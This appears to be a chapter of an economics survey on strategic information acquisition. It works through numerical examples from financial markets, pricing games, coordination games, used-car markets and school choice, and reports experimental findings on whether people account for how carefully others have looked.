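An investor who learns that an asset is underpriced buys it, which raises the price. Other investors can then infer some of what she learned from the price without paying for it. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) showed that prices therefore can't be fully revealing if information is costly. If the price revealed everything that informed investors knew, nobody would pay to become informed. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information, and an investor could profit by buying some. In their model, random changes in the asset's supply hide part of what informed investors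 know, which lets them earn back what they paid.

Suppose the gain from being informed is 10(1 − n), where n is the share of investors who are informed. If information costs 4, investors buy it until the gain falls to 4, at n = 0.6. If the cost rises to 6, n falls to 0.4. An analyst who ignored the effect of n would expect a much larger drop, to zero, because a gain fixed at 4 would not cover a cost of 6.

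Free information has a weaker effect for the same reason. If a regulator informs 30% of investors and the others still have to pay 4, only another 30% buy the information, and the informed share stays at 60%. The regulator has to inform more than 60% of investors to raise that share.

The risk of giving information away also affects what kind of information a trader wants. Viswanathan and Xing (2026), in *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model*, study a single informed trader. Market makers set the price after seeing only the total of her orders and those of people who trade for unrelated reasons. She can acquire any information at a Shannon cost, and she chooses more precise information when the other trades are more volatile, because they hide hers better.

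A single decision maker in the Shannon model never needs more than two signals when there are two states. This trader, however, chooses a continuous range of signals even if the asset can have only two values. She can place an order of any size, and market makers adjust the price to the pattern of orders they expect from her, so her profit depends on the whole distribution of her signals. Viswanathan and Xing also show that a signal with a bell-shaped distribution is always among the best, which supports a common simplification in models of this kind.

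### Wanting to know what others know

Managers who set prices often want to stay close to their competitors' prices. Hellwig and Veldkamp, in *Knowing What Others Know* (2009), show that people who want to do what others do also want to know what others know. If they instead want to act differently from others, they prefer information that others don't have.

Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp (2012), in *Information Choice Technologies*, give a compact version of the model. Each manager's ideal price is r times the average price plus (1 − r) times the state, and she loses the squared distance between her price and the ideal one. If r is positive, she wants to move with the others. If it is negative, she wants to move against them. She can learn the state exactly for a fixed fee or learn nothing. When a share α of managers is informed, the gain from being informed is

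σ² [(1 − r)/(1 − rα)]²,

where σ² is the prior variance of the state. The table shows this gain for a variance of 4.

| Share of managers who are informed | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 16.00 |
| 25% | 1.31 | 10.24 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 7.11 |
| 75% | 2.56 | 5.22 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With r = −1, information is a substitute and there is one equilibrium. At a fee of 9, for example, a third of managers buy. With r = 0.5, information is a complement, and there is more than one equilibrium at any fee between 1 and 4. At a fee of 2, for example, a manager wants to buy if all the others do, but not if none of them do.

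Managers are worse off in the equilibrium where everyone learns. If nobody learns, they all charge the same price and each loses 1 on average. If everyone learns, they set their prices perfectly, but each pays 2 for the information. They pay only because an uninformed manager's price would differ from the others'.

Several equilibria require more than complementarity. Hellwig and colleagues compare ways of learning and find that the number of equilibria depends on whether the errors in signals are each manager's own or come from a shared source. If each manager makes her own errors, as in most models of rational inattention, she wants to learn more when others do, but the effect is too weak to create a second equilibrium. Several equilibria can arise when managers choose how many of the same published reports to read. A report that the others have read helps her predict both the state and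 their prices, while one they haven't read helps her predict only the state. The value of reading another report therefore drops suddenly at the point where the others stop, so she stops there too, and any stopping point within a range can be an equilibrium.

People can also try to find out what others know, for example by asking around before they invest. Denti (2016) lets players learn about each other's information as flexibly as about the state. In investment games with few players, the only prediction is then the *risk-dominant* outcome, which is roughly the safer choice for someone unsure what the others will do. In large games, each player matters little, so players have less incentive to learn about the others, and there are again several equilibria.

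### Coordination when similar states are hard to tell apart

Many investments pay off only if enough people make them. In one standard example, each person can invest 0.4 in a project and gets back 1 if it succeeds. The project succeeds if the share of people who invest is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the strength of the economy. If everyone knows that θ is 0.7, at least 30% of them must invest for the project to succeed. There are then two equilibria, one where everyone invests and one where nobody does.

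Carlsson and van Damme showed in 1993 that this ambiguity can disappear if each player sees the state with a small random error. As the errors shrink, only one equilibrium remains. Yang (2015), in *Coordination with flexible information acquisition*, found the opposite for players who can choose any information at a Shannon cost. When this cost is low, there are several equilibria, although the players can coordinate efficiently.

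If everyone else invests exactly when θ is above 0.7, the project succeeds just above 0.7 and fails just below it, so the best thing to learn is whether θ is above or below 0.7. Learning this is feasible under mutual information, which doesn't depend on how similar states are. The same reasoning works for other cutoffs between 0 and 1, so each of them can be an equilibrium.

In *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, Morris and Yang (2021) show that this multiplicity disappears if nobody can tell apart arbitrarily close states. The probability that a person invests must then rise gradually around 0.7 instead of jumping. Over that narrow range, the share of others who invest passes through every value from 0 to 1.

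Suppose one person shifts her rule so that she invests at slightly lower values of θ. In the cases where this changes her decision, the share of others investing is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The project needs about 30% of people to invest, so it succeeds in 70% of these cases, and her additional investments earn 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 on average. She gains by shifting, and so does everyone else. People keep shifting until the cutoff reaches 0.4, where further shifts earn nothing. When information is easy to get, all equilibria are close to this one.

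In Morris and Yang's model, similar states are harder to tell apart because the cost of distinguishing two states is proportional to 1/dᵅ, where d is the distance between them. The coordination game has one equilibrium if α is at least 2 and several if α is close to 0. Pomatto and colleagues' rule, based on the squared distance, corresponds to α = 2. Replacing mutual information with such a cost mainly changes how often a single decision maker makes mistakes near the cutoff, but in a coordination game it can change which outcomes are possible. Since people in the ball-counting experiments found similar numbers harder to tell apart, a modeller should not rely on multiple equilibria that exist only under mutual information.

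### Predictions that hold for any cost of information

An analyst often doesn't know what information costs the players. Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, work out what she can still predict. They assume only that learning nothing is free, that strictly more informative signals cost strictly more, and that players can choose any information. An outcome, meaning how often each combination of actions occurs in each state, is then possible exactly when it meets two conditions:

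- *Obedience.* Each action is a best response to what the player believes when she takes it. This extends Caplin and Dean's condition of no improving action switches to games.
- *Separation.* If two signals lead to different beliefs about the state or the other players, no single action is a best response to both. Otherwise the player could merge the signals and save money.

If the players' information is fixed, obedience is the only requirement. In Denti and Ravid's example, Ann and Bob can each fund project A, fund project B or leave their money in the market. Each project is equally likely to be the better one. They get 2 each if both fund the better project, 1 each if both fund the worse one, and 0 otherwise. With fixed information, they could sometimes both stay in the market and sometimes both fund a project, but this can't happen when they choose their information. If Ann expects Bob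 to stay in the market, she gets 0 whatever she does, so she may as well fund A. She then has no reason to pay to distinguish this situation from one in which Bob funds A.

This difference disappears if the market pays slightly less than 0, because neither of them would ever use it. Denti and Ravid prove that for almost all payoffs, chosen information allows essentially the same behaviour as fixed information. An analyst therefore usually can't tell from watching a single game whether people chose their information, and has to see how they respond when the game changes.

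The players' possible welfare depends on whether their information is fixed or chosen. If it is fixed, they pay nothing for it and keep their whole gross payoff. If they chose it, the same behaviour is consistent with any net payoff between the gross payoff and what a player could get by always taking one action. In the version with the slightly worse market, the lowest possible payoff is 0.6 if information is fixed and 0.5 if it is chosen. The payoff can fall to 0.5 because Ann and Bob may always end up in the worse project, which pays 1, and each spend up to 0.5 on the information that lets them match each other.

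The distinction can reverse policy advice. Denti and Ravid consider investors who may attack a distressed financial institution, and a planner who wants to make the worst possible outcome as good as she can. By this standard, strengthening the institution may help if investors' information is fixed, but it never helps if they choose their information. The result depends on the planner's extreme caution. If she knew roughly what information costs, she could rule out the worst cases and might decide to intervene.

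### When others expect someone to be well informed

In a used-car market, buyers' beliefs about what the seller knows affect the price, even if she knows nothing. Pavan and Tirole (2025), in *Knowing your Lemon before you Dump It*, study how these beliefs change the incentive to learn.

Suppose a seller's car is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 20 to her, and is always worth 6 more to buyers. Buyers compete, so they pay what they expect the car to be worth to them, given that she is selling it. She can secretly pay 1 for an inspection that reveals the car's value.

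If buyers expect her not to inspect, they pay 16, which is the average value of 10 plus 6. The inspection would then help her only if the car is worth more than 16 to her, so it is worth 0.4, and she skips it. If buyers expect her to inspect, they know she would keep a good car, so the price falls to 12. At that price she sells only cars worth less than 12 to her, which are worth 6 to her on average and 12 to buyers. She would often regret selling at 12 without an inspection, so the inspection is now worth 1.6, and she pays for it.

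Both expectations are self-fulfilling. The seller gains more from learning when buyers expect her to learn, which Pavan and Tirole call *expectation conformity*. She earns 16 if buyers expect her to be ignorant, but only 12.6 if they expect her to be informed. Even a free inspection could hurt her, because buyers would know that she would always use it, and she would earn 13.6. She would like to convince them that she is too busy to inspect anything, but she can't prove that she hasn't inspected.

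Expectation conformity holds whenever more information makes the seller less likely to trade. This happens when the gains from trade are large, as in the example. When they are small, the price is so low that an uninformed seller keeps the car. Only an informed seller then trades, so the price does not depend on how often buyers expect her to be informed.

A subsidy for trade can therefore encourage trade directly and also remove the seller's reason to learn, which had made buyers suspicious. If the government adds 2 to the price of each car, a seller receives 16 per car even when buyers expect her to inspect. Inspecting is then worth only 0.4 to her, so she stops inspecting and sells every car. Pavan and Tirole find that, when raising public money costs little, the best subsidy is larger if sellers choose their information than if their information is fixed.

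### Do people consider how carefully others have looked?

All these models assume that people understand how others' incentives affect what they learn. In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) tested this assumption with 993 people recruited online in 2025.

In the first phase, 600 participants each looked at 20 grids of 225 balls and judged whether orange or purple was more common. The split was always 115 to 110, and there was no time limit. Half earned $1.25 for each correct answer and the other half $0.05. The better-paid group spent about 12 seconds longer on each grid and was right 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the other group.

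In the second phase, 393 new participants estimated how accurate the first group had been. Their average estimates were 62% for the better-paid people and 56% for the others. On average, they underestimated both groups but judged the difference well. However, only 55% of participants thought that the better-paid people had been more accurate, while 19% saw no difference and 25% thought they had been less accurate.

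Each participant also saw two pairs of conflicting answers, one from each pay group, and estimated which was more likely to be right. They favoured the better-paid person's answer 42% of the time, and only 22% of participants did so in both cases. Participants who were good at judging grids themselves were more likely to understand the effect of pay, but those who spent longer on the tasks were not, so carelessness is probably not the main reason people missed it.

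The last test examined the participants' own attention. They studied a grid and made a first guess, which earned nothing. They then saw the answer of someone from the first phase who had looked at another grid with the same majority colour, and made a final guess for $0.50. They knew this procedure in advance, as well as how much the other person had earned per correct answer.

Under posterior-separable costs, a participant should either copy the other person's answer without looking, or look for herself and ignore their answer. For instance, suppose a correct guess is worth 10 and λ is 10 in the Shannon model. If she looks, she will be right 73.1% of the time, for a net payoff of 6.20, so copying is better if the other person is right more than 62% of the time. She should never combine the two, because a judgement less reliable than the other person's would not change her final guess and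 so isn't worth forming. If she responds to the other person's pay at all, she should look more carefully when that pay was low.

| | Other person earned $0.05 | Other person earned $1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the grid | 25.9 seconds | 32.4 seconds |
| Accuracy of first guess | 67.6% | 68.4% |
| Changed guess after a disagreement | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Accuracy of final guess | 68% | 73% |

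When the other person was less motivated, participants spent less time on the grid and their first guesses were about equally accurate, so they did not pay more attention. Many also combined the two sources. Among those who had studied the grid for at least ten seconds, about 20% changed their guess when the other person disagreed.

Dasaratha and He conclude that these results are evidence against posterior-separable costs that treat the two colours alike and rise with accuracy, including mutual information, and against Wald's stopping problem with a constant cost of time. The results don't rule out every model of costly information. If counting becomes more tiring as it goes on, a person may reasonably start to count, lose track and then copy the other person's answer.

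Of the two findings, the one about time is weaker evidence against the models. Participants who saw answers from better-paid people had earned $1.25 per correct answer in two practice rounds, while the others had earned $0.05, so participants may have kept up the effort they started with. That can't explain the other finding, that people studied the grid and then changed their minds.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. Dasaratha and He cite one by Spurlino in which most traders did not respond to how difficult the other trader's task was, and one by Kübler and Weizsäcker in which people bought signals even when they should have copied the people who chose before them.

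### Learning about schools

Students compete for school places but can still benefit from each other's research. If one student discovers that a less popular school suits her better, she frees a place at the popular one. The next student is then more likely to be able to choose between the two schools, which gives her more reason to find out which she prefers.

Artemov and Pan (2026), in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, study this with three students and two schools. School A has one place and is worth 30 Australian dollars to whoever gets it. School B has room for everyone and is worth either 40 or 10 to each student, with equal probability. Students choose in a random order, and before choosing, each can pay to learn what B is worth to her. A student who doesn't learn this prefers A, because B is worth 25 on average.

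The first student gains 5 from learning, before subtracting the cost of learning. The second gains 2.5 if the first learns and nothing otherwise, because an uninformed first student always takes A. The third gains 1.25 if both of the others learn. Students learn less than is best for the group because they ignore the benefit to those who choose after them.

Telling students their exact place in the order encourages the first to learn but discourages the second. If the school system tells them only whether they are among the first two or last, each of the first two gains 3.75 on average from learning when the other also learns. The next table shows the best equilibrium when learning costs 3.

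| What students know about their place | Who learns | Total payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 80.00 |
| Whether they are in the first two or last | The first two | 85.25 |
| Exact place | Only the first | 84.50 |

Artemov and Pan tested this with 180 participants in Melbourne, using 27 combinations of learning costs for which theory predicts that partial information does at least as well as full information. Instead, in every combination, participants who knew their exact place did at least as well as those with partial information, who in turn did at least as well as those who knew nothing. All three groups earned less than the theory predicted.

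The two researchers trace the result to mistakes. Of the participants who knew their exact place, 40% were willing to pay more for information when those ahead of them learned, as they should in theory, compared with 33% of those with partial information about their place and 19% of those with none. The ranking of the three policies stayed the same when computer players took the other two roles and participants knew exactly what these players had learned, so a failure to coordinate on the best equilibrium can't explain the ranking.

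In theory, vague information about priorities is better because it makes students average over several possible places in the order. But students find it hard to use because they have to work out their chances in each place. The experiment therefore supports telling students their place in the order before they start their research, as New York City has done since 2022 by showing families their lottery numbers.

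Disclosure solves only part of the problem. Even when Artemov and Pan told participants their exact chance of getting into school A, many paid too much or too little for information. About 17% were willing to pay to learn the value of school B when they had no chance of getting into A and would have to attend B anyway.
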